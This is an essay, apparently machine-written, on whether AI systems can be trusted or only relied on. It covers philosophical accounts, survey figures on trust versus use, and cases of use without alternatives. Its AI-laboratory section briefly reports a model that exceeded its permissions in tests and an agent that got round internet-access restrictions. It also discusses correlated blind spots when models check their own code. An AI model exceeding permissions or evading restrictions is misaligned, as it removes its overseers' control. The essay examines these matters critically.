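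A thing's design function is what its maker intended it to do. Its etiological function is whatever useful thing earlier members of its type did that helps to explain why the type still exists. Carter (2023), in *Simion and Kelp on trustworthy AI*, quotes their example of a knife, whose design and etiological functions are both to cut. If the two functions diverge, the etiological one usually takes priority. A program whose function is to diagnose cancer ought to recognise simple tumours, and it is malfunctioning if it misclassifies them. This is the same non-moral sense of "ought" in which a heart ought to pump blood.

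On this account, a machine is more trustworthy at a task the more strongly it is disposed to do what its function requires. The requirement applies only when the machine is working normally in normal conditions. Kelp and Simion point out that a satnav nobody installs breaks no obligation. It may be just as good as an installed one. The account therefore fits the second reply very well, since choosing a satnav doesn't improve it, even when no other is available.

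The account doesn't supply the first reply, because a theory of trustworthiness doesn't settle what trust is. Kelp and Simion do think trust and reliance differ, since they argue that people may be unwilling to rely on AI systems they don't trust. But someone who wants to deny that the father trusts the careless sitter has to add a condition on trust, such as confidence.

Critics also object that the account absurdly implies that machines can betray us. Kelp and Simion answer that betrayal seems to require only a normative expectation. AI systems are subject to norms that come from their functions, so in this sense they can betray us. Kelp and Simion add that if AI systems can't betray us, then trust doesn't require the possibility of betrayal, because people plainly take themselves to trust some cars and distrust others.

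The second half of this answer, that some trust doesn't leave people open to betrayal, is safer for Kelp and Simion than the first. A failing heart isn't doing what it ought to do, but no patient thinks his heart has betrayed him as a friend might. The functional "ought" justifies a complaint that something is defective, and betrayal seems to need more than a defect.

Some defenders of non-moralised accounts also argue that we need a theory on which AI can be trustworthy, because AI systems already diagnose some cancers much better than doctors do, and patients who refuse to trust these systems will suffer. But the benefit of trusting a system is not evidence that it deserves trust, just as a father's need for a babysitter is not evidence that she will watch his child. The system's diagnostic record does support confidence in it, and would do so even if nobody benefited from trusting it.

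### The recommender system

YouTube's recommender system chooses which videos to offer a viewer. According to Carter, its function is to keep people watching and so earn money from advertising, and in doing this it has promoted conspiracy theories. If it performs this function perfectly, it seems to be perfectly trustworthy on Kelp and Simion's account, a conclusion Carter considers untenable.

Carter presents the problem as a dilemma. Some AI systems, such as programs that identify tumours or faces, have the function of representing the world accurately. Kelp and Simion could say that only functions of this kind generate the obligations that matter for trustworthiness. That would exclude the recommender, but it would also exclude AlphaCode, which Google DeepMind built to write useful computer programs and which does not seem untrustworthy. If they count other functions as well, both AlphaCode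 and the recommender can be trustworthy. Writing in early 2023, Carter puts ChatGPT in the same group as AlphaCode, because he thinks its developers optimised it for fluent conversation even if that made it less accurate.

Kelp and Simion let all functions count and deny that the result is absurd. Their account concerns trustworthiness at particular tasks. The recommender may be perfectly trustworthy at keeping people watching but not at preventing conspiracy theories, because that was never its function. They compare it to a trustworthy gang member who promptly carries out a killing his boss ordered. The killing is abhorrent, but it counts in favour of his trustworthiness as a gang member. Moral norms give us reasons to modify the recommender or stop using it, but on their view these norms don't affect how trustworthy it is.

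This is correct but incomplete. A viewer who wants to spend an hour on something worth watching isn't counting on the system to keep her watching until two in the morning. If that is the system's only function, Kelp and Simion can say that it isn't trustworthy in the matter she cares about. But the label "trustworthy AI" then tells her very little unless she also knows whose purposes the system serves. Suppose an agency trains its sitters to talk parents into longer bookings. Its best sitter may be a thoroughly trustworthy saleswoman for the agency, but the parents would still be foolish to take her advice about how long to stay out.

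### Obligations that come from social roles

Rune Nyrup makes the same objection about systems that perform their functions well while doing harm, and proposes a different source for their obligations. As Kelp and Simion describe his proposal, an AI system has whatever obligations its role in a social practice carries under the norms that *should* govern that practice. These are roughly the norms that would best help the practice achieve its overall purpose. In medicine, for example, patients need to understand a diagnosis as well as receive one. If doctors came to depend on a diagnostic system so heavily that they could no longer explain its diagnoses, the system might acquire an obligation to explain them itself.

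Kelp and Simion reply that this doesn't deal with the recommender. The practice it belongs to may exist simply to recommend videos that people will watch, and the recommender may do that perfectly. Nyrup suggests that we could define social practices as ways of coordinating that benefit everyone or let people hold one another accountable. Kelp and Simion answer that what goes on around the recommender might then not count as a social practice, so the system would get no obligations from it. They also object to the idea that machines become subject to moral norms by doing work that people used to do, since most factory equipment would then be subject to moral norms.

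The objection about definitions is a good one. The factory example is less of a problem, because role obligations needn't be moral. It isn't absurd to say that a bottling machine ought to keep the milk clean, as the worker it replaced had to, and we can say this without blaming the machine if it fails.

Nyrup's proposal can use the second reply, but it differs from the other accounts in that a lack of alternatives can affect trustworthiness. If a clinic loses its doctors and keeps only the diagnostic system, the system's role grows, and so do its obligations. It may then be less trustworthy than before, although nothing inside it has changed. The lack of alternatives therefore makes the standard harder to meet, whereas according to the babysitter objection it makes the standard easier to meet. Like Kelp and Simion's theory, the proposal would need a separate account of trust before it could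 use the first reply.

Another way to take account of a program's surroundings is to ask whether the whole arrangement, rather than the program, can be trusted. In *Beyond the algorithm*, Song, Savulescu and Dunn (2026) think that functional accounts fail to separate trust from reliance, and that the view that we can rely on AI but not trust it rules out justified trust where it is badly needed, as in medicine and finance. They defend a network account, on which trustworthiness belongs to a network of technology, developers, professionals, and social and legal institutions. If trust requires goodwill, the program can only be reliable, but the network can still be trustworthy because it includes people.

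Song and colleagues set a minimum standard for each part of the network and reject adding up weighted scores. This suits the second reply, because a minimum standard doesn't fall when a hospital has no other supplier. But Kelp and Simion had already objected to an earlier version of this account, arguing that a network can treat a group of people unjustly even if everyone in it means well and all the machines work. Minimum standards answer this objection only if at least one of them concerns how the whole network treats people.

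### Speaking only of reliability

Dorsch and Deroy (2024), in *Quasi-Metacognitive Machines*, agree with Ryan that AI systems can't be morally trustworthy, and argue that they don't need to be. In their view, trusting someone means expecting her to do the right thing for the right reasons. A data scientist is trustworthy, for example, if she makes sure her sample represents the population because she wants to avoid bias. An AI system can't appreciate the difference between right and wrong, so it can't have the right reasons. People need it to be reliable instead, and Dorsch and Deroy define reliability as consistent competence. A reliable system succeeds at its task and would also have succeeded if circumstances had differed in relevant ways.

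Dorsch and Deroy's main example is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. When someone reports that a child is being mistreated, the tool combines hundreds of pieces of data into a score, which predicts how likely child welfare services are to be involved with the case in the long term. A high enough score makes an investigation mandatory. Below that level, a human screener decides, and she may have information that the tool lacks, for instance that the parents are fighting over custody and keep reporting each other. Some users of such a tool thought it was unreliable because the score seemed to change at random when they ran it again on the same case. Dorsch and Deroy don't think that a show of moral concern from the software would help these users. They want the system to monitor the quality of its own information and show users how reliable it is.

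One measure they mention is the F1 score, which combines two proportions. Precision is the proportion of flagged cases that really were cases, and recall is the proportion of real cases that the system flagged. Suppose a tool flags 100 families, is right about 60 of them, and misses 20 others. Its precision is 60/100 = 0.6, its recall is 60/80 = 0.75, and

F1 = 2 × 0.6 × 0.75 / (0.6 + 0.75) ≈ 0.67.

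Dorsch and Deroy cite findings that suggest scores of this kind help people judge how far to rely on a system. The score is an average, so it doesn't show whether the tool is right about a particular family. But if half the screeners resign and the others have to rely on the tool more, its F1 score is still 0.67. Dorsch and Deroy can therefore give a version of the second reply in terms of reliability, because depending on a tool doesn't make it reliable.

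Defenders of moralised accounts can say that the father relies on the careless sitter without trusting her, since he doesn't expect her to do the right thing. They don't need this reply for AI systems, because on their view nobody properly trusts an AI system, however good it is.

Dorsch and Deroy claim too much when they say that making oneself vulnerable to an AI system can never be justified. They argue that its reliability gives people a reason to trust it, but its lack of moral understanding always defeats that reason. However, people can have good reasons to accept vulnerability without trusting, as the father does when his job is at risk. A screener may likewise be right to use a tool that makes fewer mistakes than she would alone. Dorsch and Deroy's claim that we should reduce the vulnerability as far as we can is more plausible.

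### What a narrow concept does to distrust

If AI systems aren't the kind of thing anyone can trust, they aren't the kind of thing anyone can distrust either. Ryan seems content with this, and says we needn't distrust AI just because we can't trust it. Viehoff thinks philosophers have overlooked the drawback. On a narrow concept of trust, someone with doubts about a system can decline to rely on it, but if she says she distrusts it, she is mistaken about what sort of thing it is.

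Often she can't decline. Viehoff observes that people sometimes rely on a thing they distrust, perhaps because they have nothing better. They feel an urge to keep checking it, and are anxious if they can't. This describes the father with the careless sitter better than Hawley's definition, which implies that he can't distrust the sitter because he relies on her. Viehoff's description therefore supports the first reply, for machines as well as for people.

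Defenders of a narrow concept can answer that people may still distrust the company that made the system. That is enough if their complaint is that the company wants to keep them watching or sell their data. If the company is honest but the system makes unpredictable mistakes, they can call the system unreliable and monitor it. So it is not obvious that there is any problem they can no longer describe. Viehoff is more concerned with the effects of using the word. Large companies make systems that are hard to understand, and their aims may differ from those of the people who have to use them. He thinks these people benefit from a word that expresses anger and suspicion, and that designers who hear it may accept a higher standard.

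Ryan fears that people who call a machine trustworthy will also credit it with goodwill or responsibility. Viehoff accepts that this could happen, but cites evidence that people willing to assess AI systems as trustworthy or untrustworthy are no more likely than others to hold the systems fully morally responsible. He expects the benefits of being able to distrust machines to outweigh the risk, but admits that this is partly an empirical question.

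Viehoff sees some reason, however, to prefer moderate accounts of trust, like Nickel's, to the thinnest ones. On such moderate accounts, a user who distrusts a system also thinks that it ought to do better and that its designers are to blame if it doesn't. If trusting a machine meant only that one had stopped checking it, distrusting it would mean only that one kept checking, and saying that one distrusted it would put little pressure on its makers.

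## AI systems used for lack of an alternative

People who distrust an AI system may have to use it anyway, much as the father has to use the careless sitter. As with the father, we can ask whether they rely on the system, are confident in it, and willingly forgo checks. It is a separate question whether the system meets a standard that doesn't depend on what else was available.

In one example, a program reads the chest scan of a patient with a persistent cough because her clinic's only radiologist has retired. A doctor at a hospital four hours away would read it, but she can't afford the journey. In a second, an employee of an insurance firm drafts her letters to customers with an AI assistant because her manager insists on it. In a third, an AI laboratory uses its own models to write and review its research code because its staff can't read everything the models produce and it expects rivals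 to overtake it if it slows down.

| User | Relies on the system? | Confident in it? | Willingly forgoes checks? | Does the system meet an independent standard? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | Yes, if she acts on the result | Only if she knows something good about its record | No, she has none to forgo | Depends on how many tumours it misses |
| Employee | Only for letters she sends without redoing the work | Often not | Not if she skips them only for lack of time | Perhaps for routine letters, less clearly for decisions about claims |
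| Laboratory | Yes, for work it builds on | More for routine code than for research judgement | Partly, since it leaves some checking to AI | Doubtful for research without supervision |

Any of these users could trust the system, at least if trust has no moral condition, but using it does not by itself amount to trusting it.

### The patient

The patient relies on the program if she gets a clear result and stops looking for the cause of her cough. If she knows nothing about the program, she is in the same position as the father with the stranger from the noticeboard. She would ask a doctor to look at the scan if she could, so the lack of a check doesn't show that she trusts the program.

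Suppose the clinic scans 10,000 people, of whom 200 have a tumour. The program finds 160 of the tumours and wrongly flags 490 of the 9,800 healthy people. It clears 9,350 people and is wrong about 40 of them, so a patient with a clear result has only about a 0.4% chance of having a tumour and may well be right to feel reassured.

But that reassurance comes mostly from tumours being rare. A program that cleared everybody would be correct for 98% of patients and would never find a tumour, whereas the clinic's program is correct for only 94.7%. So being confident in a result is different from being confident in the program. A sensible standard would set a minimum for the proportion of tumours found, which here is 80%, and a separate limit on false alarms.

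*Limits of trust in medical AI* quotes Alex John London's view that securing people's trust in a system requires close attention to its accuracy "relative to viable alternatives". This is good advice for deciding whether to use the program. If the radiologist used to find 180 of the 200 tumours, the program was the worse option while she worked there and is the best one now. But using this comparison as a standard of trustworthiness would repeat the mistake in step 5 of the babysitter argument, because the program would count as more trustworthy when she retired even though it would still miss 40 tumours.

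The patient's own doctor may not provide the check she might hope for. The same article argues that once AI systems outperform doctors at diagnosis, doctors will be obliged to defer to them. A doctor who defers can explain the result, but her agreement adds no evidence that it is right. The article concludes that patients who must rely on AI may lose opportunities for trusting relationships with their doctors. That seems plausible for diagnosis, though the patient can still trust her doctor to explain a bad result honestly and to arrange another scan.

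### The employee

An employee can use a tool without relying on it. If the manager only counts how often she opens the assistant, she can generate a letter, ignore it and write her own. She relies on the assistant when she acts on the supposition that its letter is correct and sends it. She may have little confidence in the letter but send it anyway because she has no time to check every figure before her deadline.

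The pressure to use AI doesn't have to come from a manager. Entrepreneur's *Here's What a Survey of 30,903 Professionals Reveals About Work and Burnout* (2026) describes Marc Backes, a senior software engineer whose manager isn't pushing him to use AI. He feels that the industry is, and that he will "be left behind" if he doesn't keep up. He has less need to use AI than someone who would lose her job by refusing. Even so, some developers go without it. According to TechRadar's *New study shows concerning rise in developer burnout*, 17.2% of software developers in a large 2026 survey don't use AI tools.

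### What people say about the AI they use

The broadest evidence comes from *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), a survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. The fieldwork ran from November 2024 to January 2025 (University of Melbourne, *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*, 2025). The researchers asked each respondent "How willing are you to trust AI?" about a particular application. 46% were willing, 35% were unwilling and 19% were neither. Yet 66% said that they intentionally used AI regularly.

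These totals imply that at least 20% of people use AI regularly without being willing to trust it, but many of them may be undecided. If we count only the 35% who said they were unwilling, the minimum overlap with regular users falls to 1%. The actual overlap is probably larger, but we can't calculate it from the totals.

Gillespie and colleagues define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to an AI system because one has positive expectations of it, and they measure it by people's willingness to rely on the system's output and to share information with it. Someone with no alternative may be willing to rely on a system without having positive expectations, so the survey may count some people as trusting who rely on AI only because they have to.

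More people were willing to trust AI in healthcare (52%) than in other uses, such as human resources (42%). The researchers suggest that confidence in doctors may be part of the reason. If so, the 52% figure may overstate how willing patients are to trust AI when their clinic has lost its radiologist.

The same study covers more than 32,000 workers, according to Melbourne Business School's *Media and Events*. Two in three employees reported relying on AI output without evaluating it, and half felt that they would be left behind if they didn't use AI. More than three-quarters of students had felt that they couldn't complete their work without AI's help. The feeling of needing AI is therefore common, though some of these people may just have found the tools convenient.

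Software developers make a useful comparison because many of them can judge AI output. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer website for programmers, surveys them every year, and more than 49,000 responded in 2025. Its summary, *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025), reports that use rose while trust fell. According to ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026), 84% used AI tools or planned to, up from 76% a year earlier, but 46% distrusted the accuracy of the tools, 33% trusted it, and only 3% trusted it highly.

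Stack Overflow (2026) received 30,903 survey responses from 169 countries, and 14,304 of the respondents answered a question about how much they trusted what AI tools and agents produced for them at work.

| Answer chosen | Share |
|---|---|
| I trust it when I can easily verify the output | 48.0% |
| I trust it for many tasks, but not important work decisions | 16.3% |
| I trust it for low-risk work tasks only | 16.3% |
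| I do not trust it for most work tasks | 12.3% |
| I trust it for many tasks, including important work decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or do not use AI tools | 0.5% |

Stack Overflow adds up the answers that begin "I trust it" and concludes that 87% of respondents have some trust in AI, compared with 31% the year before. But the answer options had changed, so we can't treat the difference as a rise in trust. The total also includes the most popular answer, which Keren and Nguyen would hardly count as trust. A father who says he trusts the sitter whenever he can watch her on camera is describing reliance with monitoring. Without the most popular answer, the total is about 39%.

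Neither edition used a random sample. Our World in Data notes that Stack Overflow promotes the survey mainly through its own website, blog and email list, and that anyone can take part. The percentages cover only the people who chose to answer, who may care more than other programmers about checking things for themselves.

People may also say that they don't trust a tool and yet not check its output. Sonar, a company that sells software for checking code, surveyed more than 1,100 developers who had used AI at work in the past year. @IT's *AIコーディングが日常化、だが「コードを信頼できない」「検証もやり切れない」* (2026) reports that 96% did not fully trust AI-written code to work correctly, but only 48% always checked it before adding it to a project. So at least 48% neither fully trusted the code nor always checked it. "Not fully" covers everyone from the nearly certain to the deeply suspicious, and Sonar profits when people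 worry about unchecked code. Even so, we should expect this result where checking takes a lot of effort, and 38% said that AI-written code took more effort to review than code written by people.

### Why uptake is poor evidence

Coleman's rule explains why we can't infer much about people's confidence in an AI system from their use of it. Suppose the insurance employee values a correct letter from the assistant at 10 and a wrong one at 0, and that writing the letter herself is worth 8. She should use the assistant only if she thinks it has more than a 0.8 chance of being right. If refusing to use it would earn her a bad appraisal, writing her own letter may be worth only 3, and the threshold falls to 0.3. An observer who sees her use the assistant can then conclude only that she thinks its chance of being right is above 0.3, assuming she doesn't secretly rewrite the letters.

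If uptake measured trust, the two should also rise and fall together, but in 2025 developers' use of AI tools rose while their reported trust fell. Gillespie and colleagues found a positive correlation of 0.48 between trust and use (1 would be a perfect correlation). Squaring this gives about 0.23, so differences in trust account for less than a quarter of the variation in use. Some of the correlation may come from how they measured trust, which included willingness to rely on AI, since people who are willing to rely on it will tend to use it more.

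Uptake is even poorer evidence of trustworthiness. Inferring that a system is trustworthy from its use assumes both that people use it because they trust it and that their trust is well placed. Many of the 66% might be using AI because their employers or competitors do, and those who trust it may be mistaken.

What people choose to use a system for is better evidence of their confidence in it than whether they use it at all. According to Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 73% of people who use AI coding assistants or agents use them daily. Those who develop with AI mostly generate code in areas they already know (67%) or look for faults (61%). Only 20% use it to deploy, operate or repair systems that are already serving customers. Their confidence seems to stop where mistakes become serious or hard to spot. If an employer required AI for every task,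 this pattern would disappear, and we could no longer use it as evidence of where people are confident in AI.

### The laboratory that relies on its own models

AI laboratories report how much of their own research they hand to AI. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic reports that its Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code it merged into its projects in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, it says that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, compared with less than 1% in February. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had an automated "research intern" that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still set the priorities.

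The laboratories clearly rely on this work, since later work builds on the merged code. But the figures measure uptake, so they don't show how confident anybody is or whether the models meet a standard for research. Help Net Security reported in September that humans had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents research questions from unpublished conference papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two case studies with models that already have successors can't establish much, but they suggest that good code is weak evidence of good research judgement.

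Checks are the hardest part of this case. Anthropic notes that it used its own models to rate how much of its research Claude led. This isn't necessarily a mistake, but a checker that resembles the author may share its blind spots. Suppose a model makes a serious mistake in 5 of every 100 changes to the code. An independent checker that catches 80% of such mistakes lets 1 through. If the checker is a similar model that can't see half of the mistakes at all and catches 80% of the rest, it lets through

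5 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 3.

A laboratory that assumed the two were independent would think its code was three times safer than it is. A father would make a similar mistake if he relied on a careless babysitter's twin to supervise her.

### Whether competition leaves a laboratory no choice

A laboratory partly creates its own need for AI reviewers. Its models write more code than its staff can read, and if it merged less code, people could check a larger share. The laboratory may answer that merging less would mean falling behind. Whether it lacks an alternative then depends on whether competition really forces it to merge so much.

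Suppose two laboratories can each check their work thoroughly or rush. If both check thoroughly, each gets 3, and if both rush, each gets 1. If only one rushes, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each laboratory then does better by rushing, whatever its rival does. The pressure to rush is real, but the two laboratories create it together, and both would be better off with a binding agreement to check thoroughly. Now suppose that accidents reduce the value of rushing alone to 2. A laboratory should then rush only if it expects its rival to, and a believable promise from the rival would be enough to remove the need to rush.

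It isn't clear which of these describes the industry. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for companies to coordinate on the pace of progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), which makes sense only if he thinks the pace can change. The news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed that development needs to be paced. According to ETV Bharat, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown isn't necessary. Agreeing in public is easy, so a rival has reason to wait for something it can verify.

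Semafor reported in February 2026 that Anthropic had dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. One can defend this, like the father's choice to hire the careless sitter, by arguing that the alternative is worse. That would be a reason to go ahead, but it would not improve inadequate safeguards.

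OpenAI has shown that a laboratory can refuse to release a model despite competition. In September 2026 Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within the limits of its permissions. Rivals were still releasing models, which gave OpenAI the usual competitive reason to go ahead, but it didn't let that decide whether the model was good enough.

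The patient has no comparable option, because if she refuses the program's reading, she gets no reading. OpenAI had the test results and could fall back on its existing models and a great deal of money. Not releasing a model is also easier than not using one's own models for research, although OpenAI did some of that too. A few days earlier, according to the Press Trust of India, it had announced a pause in training and other work with its most capable models after an agent got round restrictions on its internet access. A laboratory that says it has no choice but to rely on AI is usually in the father's position rather than the patient's, because it has alternatives, even if it would very much dislike them.

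### Distrust and the duties of those who remove alternatives

The clinic decides whether to install the program, and the patient has to accept the decision. *Healthy distrust in AI systems* (Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues, 2025) describes such differences using Luhmann's distinction between risk and danger. A risk is harm that may follow from one's own decision, while a danger comes from outside. The program is therefore a risk for the clinic but a danger for the patient. Luhmann connects trust only with risk, so on his view it makes no sense to expect her to trust the program. His view is too strict if trust is an attitude rather than a choice, but it explains why the clinic can't treat her use of the program as a sign of approval.

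Paaßen and colleagues argue that people in her position need room for what they call healthy distrust, a careful or negative stance, partly rational and partly emotional, towards a particular way of using AI. In their example, a health insurer uses a program to predict customers' illnesses and raises some premiums as a result. Independent agencies may have certified the program, but the company makes money when the program overestimates the risks, so customers have good reason to distrust how the company uses it. Similarly, the employee may think the assistant writes letters well but object to her firm using it to turn down claims.

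Distrust does little for people who can't act on it. Paaßen and colleagues acknowledge that workplace rules or an application for welfare may force people to follow an AI system's results even when they distrust them. They add that well-founded distrust requires something else to trust, such as one's own experience of making a diagnosis, which most patients lack. They conclude that individual vigilance isn't enough and that institutions and regulators have to act.

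Amugongo, Asino and Bidwell (2026), in *Beyond Abstract Compliance*, also object to placing the burden on users. They argue that organisations often deploy AI where people have "limited choice, voice, or recourse", and then make moral demands of these vulnerable people when the powerful should be making commitments. They regard mistrust as a legitimate response to structural injustice, and want developers to work with communities over the long term and record whom they consulted.

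If the complaint is that people lack choice, voice and recourse, whoever took these away has the strongest duty to restore or replace them. An organisation whose users can't leave, like the owner of the only garage in the valley, has less reason to be careful, so somebody else has to make sure it is.

For the patient, this might mean a way to get a human reading when her symptoms and the result don't fit, published figures on missed tumours, and a named person who must answer for mistakes. An employer that requires an AI assistant should count checking its output as part of the job, let staff refuse to sign letters they think are wrong, and not blame them for errors they had no time to find. For an AI laboratory, the most important duty is probably to accept checks by people who don't share its reasons to hurry. Anthropic has committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company,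 and OpenAI has pledged to do the same.

Such duties can also harm people by keeping a useful system out of use. Paaßen and colleagues accept that distrust may lead to too little use of AI, and they imagine an institution asking how long it must wait for everyone to get over their distrust. They answer that past cases of discrimination, surveillance and data theft, and exaggerated claims about what AI can do, justify some delay. This answer is more convincing for an insurer's scoring program than for the clinic's program. Suppose that without the clinic's program, doctors would find only 60 of the 200 tumours in time. If the clinic had to switch the program off until it could hire another radiologist, 100 patients would lose an early diagnosis.

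The objection counts against delay more than against distrust, because the patient can have the program read her scan and still doubt the result, just as the father can hire the careless sitter and ring home at every break. Some patients may be so suspicious that they skip the scan. The clinic should try to prevent that, preferably by giving them accurate figures rather than calling the program trustworthy.

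A partial check may also cost far less than a full alternative. Suppose 20 of the 40 people whose tumours the program missed are among the 1,000 cleared patients with the most worrying symptoms. If the clinic paid a doctor in another town to reread those 1,000 scans and she found 90% of the tumours, 18 more patients would be diagnosed in time. The clinic could do this without switching off the program or hiring a new radiologist.
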